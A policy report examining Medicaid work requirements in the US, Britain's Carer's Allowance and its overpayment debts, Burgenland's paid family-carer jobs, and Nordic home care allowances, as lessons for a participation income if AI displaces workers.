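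Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed poor adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas for *Medicaid Work Requirements: Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (2019). In Arkansas, the share of people aged 30 to 49 who had no insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not increase. More than 95% of those subject to the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about it.

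These figures show how a work requirement can remove many people from a program without getting many into work. Out of every 100 people in the Arkansas program, at most five could have started working or volunteering because of the requirement. If one in ten of the other 95 failed to complete the paperwork, nine or ten people would lose their insurance even though they had done nothing wrong. A government can reduce such mistakes by using data better, but it can't do much to increase the number of people whose behavior the requirement could change.

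Georgia's program, which began in July 2023, resembles a participation income in that its condition applies to a new benefit instead of an existing one. It offers Medicaid to poor adults who previously could not get it. The state had expected about 25,000 people to enroll in the first year, but only about 4,300 did. Georgia did not originally count care for a relative as a qualifying activity, which kept out some of the people a participation income is meant to help.

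The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2025 that the Georgia program had spent about $54 million on administration, roughly twice the $26 million it spent on health care. Much of the administrative money went on computer systems, which would cost less per person if more people enrolled. But having to prove 80 hours a month probably helped keep enrollment low.

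### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska introduced the new federal requirement on May 1, 2026, eight months before the deadline. Michigan Public's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (2026) reported that the first people would lose coverage on August 1. It is too early to tell whether the requirement has raised employment, but Nebraska's plans give some idea of how much data matching can do.

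Nebraska told KFF Health News that about 70,000 people were subject to the requirement and that 72% of them would probably not have to do anything, because existing records showed their work or exemption. The other 28%, about 19,600 people, would have to send evidence. The state also accepts any one qualifying month since a person's last renewal, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. Someone who worked in March but not since could keep her coverage in July.

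The Urban Institute, a research group, estimated that about 25,000 Nebraskans could lose coverage (The Washington Times, 2026). The state expected to ask only 19,600 people for evidence, so the two estimates can't both be right. In the early months, Nebraska also planned to let people declare that they met the requirement. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), a critical article from a university health policy center, warns against judging the policy by this lenient early period.

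PBS News describes an applicant who, early on, reported being unemployed at renewal and wrongly lost coverage immediately instead of getting 30 days to respond. Paperwork was a problem even before the requirement. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that 53% of people who lost Medicaid at renewal had not completed the process, so the state had not established that they were ineligible. From 2027, adults subject to the requirement will have to renew every six months instead of every year, which doubles the opportunities for error.

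CMS projects that the requirement will reduce national enrollment by 2.3 million people in the 2027 fiscal year and by more than 3 million later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*. That is about one in nine, and later about one in seven, of the 20 million adults in the group. The government would save money, but if the results resemble those in Arkansas, many of those who lost coverage would be people who had met the requirement or should have been exempt.

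### From health insurance to cash

People would probably report their activities more carefully for a participation income than for Medicaid. A healthy person may not notice that her insurance has lapsed until she needs a doctor, but she will notice if $1,000 doesn't arrive. Fewer people would therefore lose a cash payment because they had never heard of the condition. Those who did lose it might fall behind on the rent within weeks.

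Medicaid exempts carers instead of counting their hours, and a participation income could do the same. Officials only need to establish that a woman's son is disabled and that she looks after him, not whether she spent 70 or 90 hours with him last month. The drawback is that someone who does a little for a disabled relative might get the same exemption as someone who provides round-the-clock care. This matters more if the government is paying cash, because more people would have a reason to claim.

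Both schemes also need organizations that can supervise volunteers. If 5,000 Nebraskans lost their jobs and tried to keep their insurance through community service, nonprofits and public bodies would have to organize and record 400,000 hours of service every month. A food bank that needs ten volunteers would struggle to find useful work for a hundred. De Wispelaere and Stirton's trilemma concerns how officials check participation, but if enough people lost their jobs, there might also be too few volunteer places for everyone who needed one.

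The Medicaid law makes some allowance for job shortages. States can ask to excuse people in counties where unemployment reaches 8%, or one and a half times the national rate if that is lower. If the national rate were 4%, the threshold would be 6%. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so a county could lose a large share of its jobs to AI without reaching the threshold. Its residents would still have to do 80 hours of work, study or community service each month, unless they were exempt for another reason.

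## The UK's Carer's Allowance

Britain has had a national payment for carers since 1976. It avoids much of the difficulty of checking care at home because carers do not have to log their hours. Officials instead rely on two things the government already records: the disability benefit of the person who needs care and the carer's earnings. The disability benefit check has caused little trouble, but the earnings check left tens of thousands of carers in debt.

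### The rules and the rate

In 2026–27, Carer's Allowance pays £86.45 a week to someone who spends at least 35 hours a week looking after a person on a qualifying disability benefit. These benefits include Attendance Allowance, for older people, and the daily living part of Personal Independence Payment, for younger adults. The carer does not have to be a relative but cannot be a full-time student. Carers lose the whole payment if they earn more than £204 a week after tax, social insurance contributions and certain expenses, such as paying for substitute care while they work. Their savings and their partner's income do not affect eligibility, so the allowance avoids the household means test that Atkinson objected to. These rules apply in England and Wales, while Scotland now has its own version.

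Carer's Allowance of £86.45 a week works out at £2.47 an hour for 35 hours of care, less than a fifth of the adult minimum wage of £12.71. Centre for Care's *The Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, a commentary by University of Sheffield researchers, cites a government survey in which 52% of claimants provided 65 or more hours of care in a typical week. For them, the allowance comes to at most £1.33 an hour. It is meant to replace some of the income people give up to care, and to recognize what they do. The government does not present it as a wage, unlike Burgenland in Austria, which employs family carers.

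The Department for Work and Pensions paid £3.7 billion in Carer's Allowance to 903,000 people in 2023–24 and expected to spend £4.5 billion in 2025–26. Women make up 72% of recipients below pension age. Another 355,000 people qualified but received nothing, most of them pensioners, because nobody can draw the full allowance and a full state pension together.

### Checking care without counting hours

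The father's disability benefit is evidence that he needs help, since he had to prove this to get it. The government pays only one carer for each disabled person, to prevent several people from claiming for the same care. The earnings limit is meant to check that the carer has time to provide 35 hours of care. In the government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), the disability policy expert Liz Sayce calls the limit "a very imperfect proxy".

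The earnings limit is an imperfect measure of whether someone has time to provide care, because carers' hourly pay varies more than their time does. A carer on the minimum wage can work 16 hours a week and stay within the limit, while one earning £25 an hour can work only eight, although her shorter hours leave her more time to care. Even the carer who works 16 hours and provides 35 hours of care has 117 hours left in the week.

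The other rules exclude some people who provide a lot of care. A woman who cares for her mother for 20 hours a week and her disabled brother for another 20 gets nothing, because claimants must spend at least 35 hours a week caring for one person. If two sisters each care for the same man for 35 hours a week, only one of them can claim. Eligibility also depends on the benefits of the person receiving care. About half of claimants look after someone on Personal Independence Payment, according to Centre for Care, so stricter rules for that benefit could end a carer's allowance even if she kept providing the same care.

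De Wispelaere and Stirton predicted this kind of error when they tried to write simple rules for a participation income. The British rules do spare carers home visits and timesheets, and they seem to let through fairly little incorrect spending overall. From sample checks, the department estimated that overpayments made up 3.9% of spending in 2024–25. But most claimants have no job, and the rules work much less well for those who do.

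### The earnings cliff and a taper

Suppose a woman on Carer's Allowance works part-time in a shop and takes home £205 a week for 26 weeks, £1 over the weekly limit. She earns £26 too much in total. Because she is not entitled to any of the allowance in those weeks, she owes the department 26 × £86.45, or £2,247.70. Officials may add a £50 civil penalty if she failed to report the change.

Under a taper, she would lose only part of the allowance. If the allowance fell by 55 pence for every pound earned above £204, the same rate at which Universal Credit falls as earnings rise, she would lose 55 pence a week. Over 26 weeks her debt would be £14.30, and she would be £11.70 better off from earning the extra £26. The table shows how the same taper would work at other levels of pay.

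| Weekly take-home pay | Pay plus allowance under the cliff | Pay plus allowance under a 55p taper |
|---|---|---|
| £204 | £290.45 | £290.45 |
| £205 | £205.00 | £290.90 |
| £250 | £250.00 | £311.15 |
| £300 | £300.00 | £333.65 |
| £370 | £370.00 | £370.00 |

Under the present rules, a carer who takes home between £204 and £290.45 a week has less money than if she had stopped at £204. On the minimum wage, and ignoring tax, she would have to work nearly seven more hours a week to make up for the lost allowance.

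A taper would cost more, because people taking home up to about £361 a week would receive something. Starting the taper lower would limit the cost but take money from people who now get the full allowance. With a taper of 40 pence in the pound from £150, a carer on £204 would lose £21.60 a week. *Carer's Allowance Call for Evidence*, which the department issued in July 2026, asked the public to choose between a higher starting point with a steep reduction and a lower one with a gentle reduction.

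A taper would also require more precise information. Officials now need to know only whether a carer earns more than the limit. Under a taper, every change in earnings above the starting point would change the allowance. Mistakes would be smaller, but they could be more frequent unless computers took earnings directly from tax records. The department's systems cannot do this yet, and its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) says a taper is several years away.

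Sayce heard several suggestions for interim measures. Staff could work out the reduction by hand, or add up a carer's pay at the end of the year and recover only what she had earned above the limit. A limit on working hours could replace the limit on earnings. The government could drop the earnings limit for anyone who can prove she provides 35 hours of care a week, but officials would then have to check those hours, and the limit was supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

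### Universal Credit

About two-thirds of recipients also claim Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. It includes an extra sum for carers, the carer element, which was £201.68 a month in 2025–26. But Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance they receive.

At the 2025–26 rate, Carer's Allowance came to about £361 a month. If a household on Universal Credit claimed it, their Universal Credit fell by the same amount. The household gained only the carer element of Universal Credit, about £47 a week, which it could have had without claiming Carer's Allowance. Some carers still have good reasons to claim both. The allowance goes to the carer herself, doesn't change with her partner's wages, and brings social insurance credits that count toward her pension and some working-age benefits.

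Carer's Allowance costs about £4.5 billion a year, but if two-thirds of recipients would otherwise get the same money through Universal Credit, its net cost is closer to £1.5 billion.

Universal Credit should protect many carers from the earnings cliff. If the woman in the shop was on Universal Credit, her household should have received about £2,250 more during the 26 weeks when she was not entitled to the allowance. That is roughly the amount she owes the department. The law requires officials to offset the two sums, but the computer systems for the two benefits are not linked. Sayce heard that staff often took six months to pay the missing Universal Credit, and that some carers had repaid their debts without ever receiving it. The department does not expect to start offsetting the sums automatically before 2027–28.

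### How the debts built up

Many carers work irregular shifts, so their pay goes above the limit in some weeks and below it in others. A carer who takes home £180 one week and £220 the next averages £200, which is within the current limit. She keeps the allowance every week if officials use the average, but loses it every second week if they look at each week separately.

The law lets officials average fluctuating earnings over a regular cycle of work, over five weeks or over some other suitable period, but it does not specify when they must. After a tribunal decision in 2012, the department concluded that it could average only when looking ahead, not when reviewing past pay. In 2020 it gave staff instructions so restrictive that several told Sayce they had never had a case that qualified. Meanwhile the government told carers on its website that it might average their earnings. Many assumed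 this meant over a whole tax year, and one complained that only the department knew the rules.

The department had the information to warn people early. Since 2018, the tax authority has sent it an automatic alert when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit. But from 2020–21 to 2023–24, staff investigated only about half of these alerts, because that was enough to meet the savings target used to justify the system. The software that ranked the alerts did not factor in how far a carer's pay was above the limit. One alert stayed in the system for more than five years. When staff opened a case, they could demand repayment for every week, as far back as 2019, in which the carer had earned too much. Some carers knew the department received their pay data and assumed from its silence that nothing was wrong.

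A rise in the minimum wage could put a carer in debt. One woman worked 15 hours a week at the minimum wage, which rose by 4.9% while the earnings limit rose by 2.5%. Her pay then exceeded the limit by 15 pence a week. By the time officials noticed, she owed more than £2,000, although she had earned less than £5 above the limit in total. The government has since tied the limit to 16 hours' pay at the minimum wage, which should prevent such cases.

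Sayce found that between 2019 and 2024, officials detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who had paid work. In February 2025, about 86,900 people still owed money for this reason. Most debts were modest. The average new overpayment from all causes fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, but officials identified 339 overpayments of more than £10,000 in 2023–24.

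Carers told Sayce that the demands left them ashamed and frightened, and some had considered or attempted suicide. Others had given up jobs they valued as a break from caring, or stopped claiming money they were entitled to, because they could not face another debt. In 2024–25, carers received 46% of the civil penalties the department issued across all its benefits. BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report* also says the Guardian found that hundreds of carers had been convicted of benefit fraud. Officials consider the size of an overpayment when deciding whether to open a criminal investigation, so the earnings cliff can make a small breach look serious.

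There is weaker evidence on how common the harm was. As Sayce acknowledges, people who had suffered were more likely to come forward, and the department had collected almost no data on what happened to carers after it asked for the money back. In a survey by the department, 92% of Carer's Allowance customers were satisfied with the service. Sayce attributes the high rate of overpayment mainly to unclear rules rather than carers' mistakes, but could not establish how many debts came from averaging and how many from simpler causes, such as starting a job without reporting it.

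### The government's response

The government published the review in November 2025 and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations, in whole or in part. It rejected a proposal to stop counting overpayments as fraud in official statistics where no one had found an intention to deceive. In *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*, a minister assured carers that the problem did not affect many cases. It affects few recipients overall, since only about one in six has earnings, but many of those with jobs.

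The department has rewritten its guidance on averaging and secured money to check every alert. It is also reassessing overpayments made between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025, the dates given in *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025). Stephen Timms, the minister responsible, announced the start of this work on 13 April 2026 in *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). He said the department would review over 200,000 cases, with £75 million of funding over three financial years, and he expected about 25,000 carers to have debts reduced, canceled or refunded.

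These figures suggest that most people with debts will get nothing back. *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, the government's press release, limits the reassessment to overpayments that arose because the guidance misstated the law on irregular earnings. Sayce had also wanted the department to cancel debts that arose because carers could not tell which work expenses they could deduct. She considered whether this would be unfair to carers who had turned down shifts to stay under the limit, but thought it worse to demand money from people who could not have known they were breaking the rules.

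The department has deleted its records of some older cases, so it plans to open an online form in late 2026 for people to ask for a reassessment. In the latest update, an October parliamentary question and answer titled *Carer's Allowance* (Milne and Timms, 2026), Timms told the MP John Milne that officials already had the information they needed in the vast majority of cases. He did not say how many they had finished. Centre for Care feared that case-by-case review would take a long time, and criticized the government for offering no compensation or official apology.

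### Carers' work, poverty and health

Recipients of Carer's Allowance are less likely to have a job than other adults, and more likely to be poor or ill. Caring explains some of this, but it is hard to tell how much is due to the benefit itself.

In government research from 2020–21, 69% of claimants without paid work gave their caring responsibilities as the main reason, and the earnings limit was only one of several factors they considered. But in a 2024 survey by the charity Carers UK, about 41% of carers said they had left a job because of the limit. Carers chose whether to answer that survey, so those with the worst experiences may be overrepresented. The limit probably does more to hold down the hours and pay of carers who have jobs than to keep other carers out of work.

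The April 2025 rise in the earnings limit, from £151 to £196 a week, may provide a better test. It made an estimated 61,000 more people eligible, and the department is studying how carers responded. If many took on more hours of paid work, the old limit was holding them back.

Carers UK told the review that 33% of people who receive Carer's Allowance and no other benefit are in poverty, compared with 18% of non-carers. Centre for Care puts the rate for all claimants at 62%, or about half a million people. The allowance excludes anyone with substantial earnings, so its recipients would have low incomes even if it had no effect on their behavior, and neither figure shows that it makes people poor. But a payment of £86.45 doesn't make up for a lost wage, and for a household on Universal Credit it adds nothing beyond the carer element.

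Research for the department in 2011 found that claimants had considerably worse health than working-age people in general, and worse health than other people who provided a lot of care. Heavy caring can damage health, but people who are already unwell may also be more likely to leave work and become the family's carer. The debts are the clearest case of the benefit itself doing harm, because carers linked their anxiety and sleeplessness directly to the repayment demands.

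### Ireland's higher payment

In 2026, Ireland pays a carer under 66 who looks after one person up to €270 a week, well over twice the British rate, but it applies a means test. The payment falls gradually as income rises, and the test counts a partner's income as well as the carer's. In July 2026, the government raised the weekly income it ignores from €625 to €1,000 for a single person, and from €1,250 to €2,000 for a couple. It has promised to abolish the means test.

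Ireland also limits carers to 18.5 hours a week of work or study outside the home. This measures a carer's available time more directly than an earnings limit does, and it lets a nurse and a cleaner work the same hours even if their pay differs. But hours are harder to check than earnings because tax records don't show them, so officials may have to ask employers or rely on the carer's word. A carer with a high-earning husband has done better in Britain, where she gets the allowance whatever he earns, but Ireland's reforms have removed much of that difference.

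### If carers lose their jobs to AI

If AI removed a large share of jobs, fewer British carers would reach the earnings limit. But some might replace a steady job with occasional shifts or freelance work, and they would face the same trouble with fluctuating pay. A government that expects this kind of work to grow would need to decide how to average earnings before it makes the first payment.

The earnings limit would also become a weaker check on whether claimants provide care. While most people have jobs, low earnings are some sign that a person has time to look after someone. If millions of people had no work, almost anyone could meet the limit, including relatives who provided very little care. The rule of one carer for each disabled person would still limit the number of claims. The disability assessment would come under more pressure, because it would be the main test a family had to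 pass to receive both payments.

The British experience also does not show that an allowance would draw displaced workers into care, because surveys record what recipients do but not how much care they would have provided without the money. Many were probably caring already, so much of the spending may pay for care that would have happened anyway. The allowance is better targeted than a UBI at people who have lost wages by caring, but someone who had just lost a full-time job could not live on £86.45 a week.

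## Wages for family carers in Burgenland, Austria

Burgenland, a small state in eastern Austria, pays some family carers a wage instead of an allowance. Since October 2019, a state-owned nonprofit company has hired people to look after a relative at home. They get health insurance, pension credits and five weeks of vacation, like other employees. *Pflege zu Hause* (Pekovics, 2026) reports that a full-time carer earned €3,325 a month before tax and €2,354 after tax in June 2026. The after-tax wage is roughly five times the British Carer's Allowance.

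### How the jobs work

Austria grades people's need for care from level 1 to level 7 and pays them a monthly care benefit that rises with the level. Burgenland offers jobs only to carers of people at level 3 or above. The level sets the carer's hours, and therefore her pay. The table shows the terms in 2022, taken from *Evaluierung des Anstellungsmodells für betreuende Angehörige im Burgenland* (Wallner, Graf and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation the state government commissioned from FH Burgenland, a university of applied sciences.

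| Care level | Paid hours a week | Net monthly wage | Share of the care benefit that goes toward the wage | Nurse visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | €1,022 | 90% | Once a month |
| 4 | 30 | €1,443 | 80% | Twice a month |
| 5 | 40 | €1,750 | 80% | Twice a month |
| 6 and 7 | 40 | €1,750 | 60% | Once a week |

The person receiving care also contributes any income above the social assistance rate, which was €978 a month in 2022. A father at level 4 with an average pension of €1,350 and a care benefit of €712.70 would have paid the company €570 from the benefit and €372 from his pension, or €942 in total. Two nurse visits would have cost him up to €52 more, leaving him about €1,070. His daughter would have taken home €1,443 for 30 hours a week.

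If the two shared their money, her job left them only about €450 a month better off, because his contribution equalled about two-thirds of her take-home pay. Over a year they gained around €8,300, since Austrian employees usually get 14 monthly salaries. They gained less if she gave up unemployment benefit or another wage to take the job. If the father's pension had been €2,100, he would have had to contribute about €1,690 a month, more than she took home. Professionals told Wallner and colleagues that some families with higher pensions decided against the job for this reason.

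Before the company hires a carer, an adviser visits the home to assess what help the person needs. The carer then has a year to complete a free 100-hour course. Her contract covers help with tasks such as meals, getting dressed, shopping and housework, but not nursing. If she also changes a wound dressing, she does so as a private individual.

Unlike British carers, paid family carers in Burgenland have to keep a timesheet and tick off the tasks they do each day. But they can record only work done on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. (from 6 a.m. if they look after a child). Nearly all the carers Wallner and colleagues interviewed said they usually worked more hours than their contract specified, including nights and weekends. One said, "You can only write what the system allows anyway." The timesheets are therefore a poor record of how much care people provide.

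### Who took the jobs

Wallner and colleagues analyzed data on all 325 jobs that had started by the end of March 2022. They also interviewed 167 current and former carers and 38 professionals, most of them advisers and nurses. About 77% of the employed carers were women, and more than half were over 50. Daughters held 110 of the jobs, mothers 51 and sons 41.

About 43% of the carers had been registered with the employment service just before they were hired, 24% had been employees, and 19% homemakers. The program therefore gave many unemployed people a job, which makes it more relevant to AI job loss than most carer payments, but it also drew some people out of other work. Michaela Fischer, whom Pekovics interviewed, had found it almost unmanageable to work full-time while helping both her parents. She joined the program in 2019 and now looks after her 77-year-old father.

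The evaluation had no control group, so Wallner and colleagues cannot say how many of these carers would have found different work or stopped providing care without the wage. Many told the interviewers that they had already been doing the same work unpaid, which means much of the spending may be for care they would have provided without pay.

Pekovics reports that the program employed about 400 people in June 2026 and had employed nearly 800 since it began. Land Burgenland's *Sozialbericht 2023/2024* (2026), the state's social report, counts about 188,000 residents of working age, so only about one in 470 had such a job. The state expected 15 new hires a month in 2021, but the number of employed carers rose by 41 that year.

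### Satisfaction, strain and the quality of care

The carers generally said the job suited their situation, and many hoped the program would continue. They particularly valued the wage, the insurance and the pension credits. The carers who agreed to be interviewed may have been more satisfied than the rest, and some spoke in front of the person they looked after, which could have discouraged complaints.

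Many carers also described the work as physically or mentally exhausting. Once the state funds a carer's wage, the family can no longer get home help, day care or short stays in a care home at the subsidized price, because the state regards this as paying twice. A daughter with a 40-hour contract may be able to afford less help than she could before. The program is supposed to arrange replacement care when a carer is ill or on vacation, but local services often lack the staff. Some carers officially took vacation but went on caring as usual. Most relied on other relatives to fill in, and those without any were at particular risk of burnout.

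The wage also changed some family relationships. One carer said her grandmother now thought she could order her around, because the money came from the grandmother.

Wallner and colleagues could not judge the quality of care because they did not have the nurses' reports. The files they examined showed that nurses had made the required number of visits, but not whether the nurses had found serious problems. Of the 76 files they examined on people who had died, 37 lacked the initial assessment of what help the person needed. Burgenland's rules require more checks than Britain's, but the evaluation provides little evidence that these checks protect people from poor care.

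### What the jobs cost

Wallner and colleagues compared costs mainly from the point of view of the person receiving care. In their example, a man at level 4 has about €2,060 a month from his pension and care benefit. The table shows what he would have left in 2022 after paying for each kind of care.

| Arrangement | Care he gets | Left each month |
|---|---|---|
| Employed relative | 30 paid hours a week | €1,070 |
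| Home help | 80 hours a month | €660 |
| Live-in carer | Someone in the house day and night | €600 |
| Care home with social assistance | Full-time care, a room and meals | €320 |

Social assistance can also reduce the price of home help. Wallner and colleagues calculate that the father would then have about €1,000 left, but they seem to have misapplied the rule. They count half of his entire income up to about €1,290, but under the rule they cite, only the part above roughly €1,080 counts. If the rule were applied as written, he would have about €1,540 left, much more than if his daughter took the job of caring for him. He would get fewer hours of care with home help, but she could keep another job.

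In 2020, the state paid about three quarters of the carers' labor costs, and families' contributions covered the rest. The company also spent 14% of its total staff costs on advisers and administrators. At the June 2026 wage, a full-time carer's gross pay is €46,550 a year. If families still contributed a quarter, the state would pay about €35,000 of this, plus most of the employer's social insurance contributions. Pekovics reports that 155 people earned the full-time wage, so their gross pay alone comes to about €7.2 million a year. The net cost to Austria's public budgets is lower, because carers pay tax and social insurance and some would otherwise claim unemployment benefits.

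Paying a relative for an hour of care costs the state less than paying for an hour of home help. The full-time wage is about €22 an hour before employer contributions, while in 2022 the state was already paying €35.93 toward each hour of home help. But a home help is an additional carer, whereas the relative may have been providing the care anyway.

The jobs could save the state money if they keep people out of care homes. In the 2022 example, a care home charged nearly €3,700 a month, and social assistance would have paid almost €2,000 of it. At 2026 wages, the state's share of a 30-hour carer's gross pay would be about €2,200 a month. Care home fees have probably risen since 2022, but the saving may still be small. The state would save nothing on care home fees if the man would have stayed at home anyway.

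### Changes since the evaluation

Wallner and colleagues recommended that the state take less of the care benefit, match paid hours to actual need and let employed carers buy subsidized help. They also wanted more replacement care, psychological support for carers and help finding work after the job ends. They suggested opening the jobs to people outside the family, because some willing neighbors and distant relatives did not qualify.

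The state has acted on part of this. Lazarus' *Burgenland* (2023) reported in October that trusted non-relatives could join from 2024, and Land Burgenland's *Burgenländisches Sozialhilfegesetz 2000, Änderung* (2023) removed the restriction to relatives from the law the next month. Land Burgenland's *Richtlinien des Landes Burgenland für die Förderung der Betreuung von pflegebedürftigen Personen*, in force since January 2025, include neighbors, friends and acquaintances. They let carers live up to 30 minutes away, instead of 15, and in some cases of severe dementia or very heavy need they allow a live-in carer as well. A family's contribution cannot exceed the full cost of employing the carer.

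The extension to non-relatives has hardly changed who does the work, since they made up only about 15 of the 400 carers in June 2026. The program is also not a job guarantee, because the state can turn down a carer who meets every condition. The 2025 rules limit funding to what is in the state budget and give nobody a legal right to it.

On April 1, 2026, Burgenland assigned each of its 28 new care regions to one of six providers. In a parliamentary question, *Neue Pflegeregionen im Burgenland führen zu Monopolstellung*, Belakowitsch (2026) objected that frail people had to change carers overnight and that each provider now had a local monopoly. She did not mention employed relatives, but the change could affect them too, because they depend on local providers for nurse visits and replacement care. Some may have had to change nurses, and a family whose provider is short of staff may be unable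 to get subsidized help elsewhere.

### Whether a wage gives carers more choice

Land Burgenland promotes the jobs as a way for people who need care to stay in their own homes without putting their relatives at a disadvantage. Paying a wage recognizes care as work, and it gives women who used to depend on their husbands their own income. A discussion paper from pflegenetz (2021), an Austrian nursing publication, adds that carers of working age no longer have to turn to social assistance, which may require them to use up their assets first.

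The pension credits matter most to people who had none before, such as homemakers, for whom even a few years of contributions could make a noticeable difference in old age. Fewer than 30% of the carers had no pension coverage immediately before they were hired, since employees and many unemployed people were already building up credits.

Critics fear that the wage will lead families to expect daughters to provide care. Wallner and colleagues share this concern, since women hold three-quarters of the jobs. The pay is also modest. At 2022 wages, the average carer took home about €19,900 a year, while the median employee in Burgenland had already earned almost €23,600 in 2019. Some carers said they could afford to take the job only because their partner earned enough. Economists have measured how payments for child care at home affect mothers' employment in Finland and Norway, but the Burgenland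 evaluation had no control group, so it cannot show whether the wage keeps women out of other work.

*The Formal Employment of Family Caregivers* (2024), a study by researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, examines how carers in two Austrian employment programs experienced the move from unpaid to paid care. It concludes that the effect of these jobs depends on the welfare state around them. They can strengthen a person's right to care for a relative or add to the pressure to do so. A wage widens a daughter's choice only if she could also say no, which requires a care home with a free place or home help at the hours her father needs it.

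By this standard, Burgenland gives carers only a limited choice, because many care homes have waiting lists and home services are short of staff. A carer also cannot choose her hours. If her father is at level 5, she must take a 40-hour contract or none, so she can't share the job with her brother or combine a shorter contract with part-time work elsewhere. FORBA (2025), a study of carers with jobs, finds that Austrian policy still treats family carers mainly as a resource for long-term care and offers little to those who want to combine care with employment. Carers outside the program receive no replacement for lost earnings, as the pflegenetz paper points out, even if they provide just as much care. Pensioners cannot be employed under the program, but there is a separate top-up for those with low household incomes.

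The job also ends when the relative dies. Under Land Burgenland's *Burgenländisches Sozialhilfegesetz 2000, Änderung* (2019), the law that set up the program, funding stopped at the end of the month in which a death or other terminating event occurred. One carer told Wallner and colleagues that after the death she received only a letter of dismissal. Of the 87 jobs that had ended by March 2022, 52 ended with a death. They had lasted ten months on average, but the program was only two and a half years old, so longer jobs had not had time to end.

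A woman who has spent several years caring for her father may be in her late fifties when she has to look for other work, which would be even harder if AI had eliminated many jobs in the meantime. The 2025 rules list home helper training as one way to recruit more care workers, and some former employees of the program had already taken this training by 2022. It required 200 hours of theory and 200 hours of practice, and they got no credit for the basic course because it had no exam.

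## Payments to parents who care for children at home in Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway pay parents whose young children don't use a full-time place in public day care. In Finland the amount has varied between towns and over time, which provides a comparison that the Burgenland evaluation lacked. Economists have used this variation to estimate the payment's effects on mothers' employment and on children.

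### The rules and who claims

Finnish parents can claim the home care allowance from the end of their parental allowance until their youngest child turns three. The basic rate is €377.68 a month before tax, plus smaller sums for siblings, according to *Child home care allowance*, the 2026 guide from Kela, the social insurance agency. Families on low incomes get up to €202.12 more. Some towns add their own supplement. Kuhmo, for example, pays €100 a month, according to the city's *Municipal supplement to the child home care allowance*.

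Parents can receive the allowance only if the child does not have a place in municipal day care. Towns can check this easily because they know which children have places, and nobody has to count hours of care. Parents may have jobs while they receive the allowance if, for example, a grandmother or someone they hire looks after the child.

Norway introduced its cash benefit in 1998 for children under three but has since narrowed it. The welfare agency, Nav, now pays 7,500 kroner a month for a child aged 13 to 19 months with no day care place. The benefit falls in steps as day care hours rise, to 3,000 kroner for 17 to 24 hours a week and to nothing at 33 hours.

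More than 80% of Finnish mothers use the allowance for at least a couple of months, according to *Paying Moms to Stay Home* (Gruber, Kosonen and Huttunen, 2023). The paper describes claimants as predominantly mothers but gives no percentage. An earlier version puts the share of children under three in formal day care at 27% in Finland and 54% in Norway. The number of Finnish recipients fell by 12% in 2025, or about 10,000 families, as births declined, according to *Home care support* (2026), a news report translated by Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive. Norway's benefit reaches fewer families. Nav's *Stor nedgang i mottakere av kontantstøtte* reports that in December 2024 it covered 24.5% of children of eligible age in Agder county and 10.7% in Troms, though December figures are always low.

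Both countries have debated further limits. Kela's *Government proposes changes to child home care allowance starting 1 January 2027* (2026) describes a Finnish bill that would require claimants to have lived in Finland or elsewhere in the European Economic Area for three years. The government told the Finnish Parliament that it wanted to encourage immigrant women in particular to take jobs. In the Anna Lindh Foundation's *Familia Challenges Home Care Allowance Reform* (2026), Familia, a group for intercultural families, objects that the rule would treat immigrant families unequally.

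The bill would also limit the allowance to parents who look after the child themselves. That could work against the government's aim, because a working mother whose own mother minds the baby would lose the allowance. In Norway, a motion in parliament's 2025–26 session proposed replacing the cash benefit with support for families waiting for a day care place.

### How the Finnish study isolated the effect

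Gruber and colleagues compared towns rather than individual mothers. Mothers who claim the allowance for a long time may have wanted to stay at home anyway, so comparing them with other mothers could exaggerate its effect. Some towns paid a supplement, typically about €200 a month, and towns introduced or changed their supplements in different years. The researchers used national registers from 1988 to 2019 to track what happened to mothers and children in these towns.

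Suppose 30% of mothers of one-year-olds in a town have jobs, and the share falls to 28% after the town introduces a €200 supplement. In a town that changes nothing, the share rises from 30% to 30.5% over the same years. Without the supplement, the first town's share would probably have risen by half a point too, so the estimated effect is a fall of 2.5 percentage points, or 1.25 points for each €100.

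This method assumes that employment in the two towns would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption could fail if a shortage of day care places both led a town to raise its supplement and kept mothers at home. Gruber and colleagues found no sign that mothers' employment was already diverging in the three years before a change, which makes this less likely. They also got broadly similar results when they compared only towns that introduced a supplement with towns that never had one.

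The table gives their main estimates for an extra €100 a month when the child was one, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors. They count a mother as employed if her earnings for the year were above 60% of the median for women with children.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of €100 a month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother employed | 27% | −1.27 points | −1.56 to −0.98 |
| Mother's annual earnings | €6,454 | −€194 | −€316 to −€72 |
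| Allowance received in the year | €2,787 | +€273 | €175 to €372 |
| Child fails a cognitive test at age 4 or 5 | 25% | +1.78 points | 0.92 to 2.64 |
| Child enters academic high school | 52% | −0.60 points | −0.91 to −0.29 |
| Child convicted of a crime at age 15 to 18 | 4% | +0.22 points | 0.10 to 0.34 |

### Mothers' and fathers' work

Mothers earned about 71 cents less for each extra euro of allowance they received. The 2022 version, *Paying moms to stay home*, found similar responses among mothers with and without a college education.

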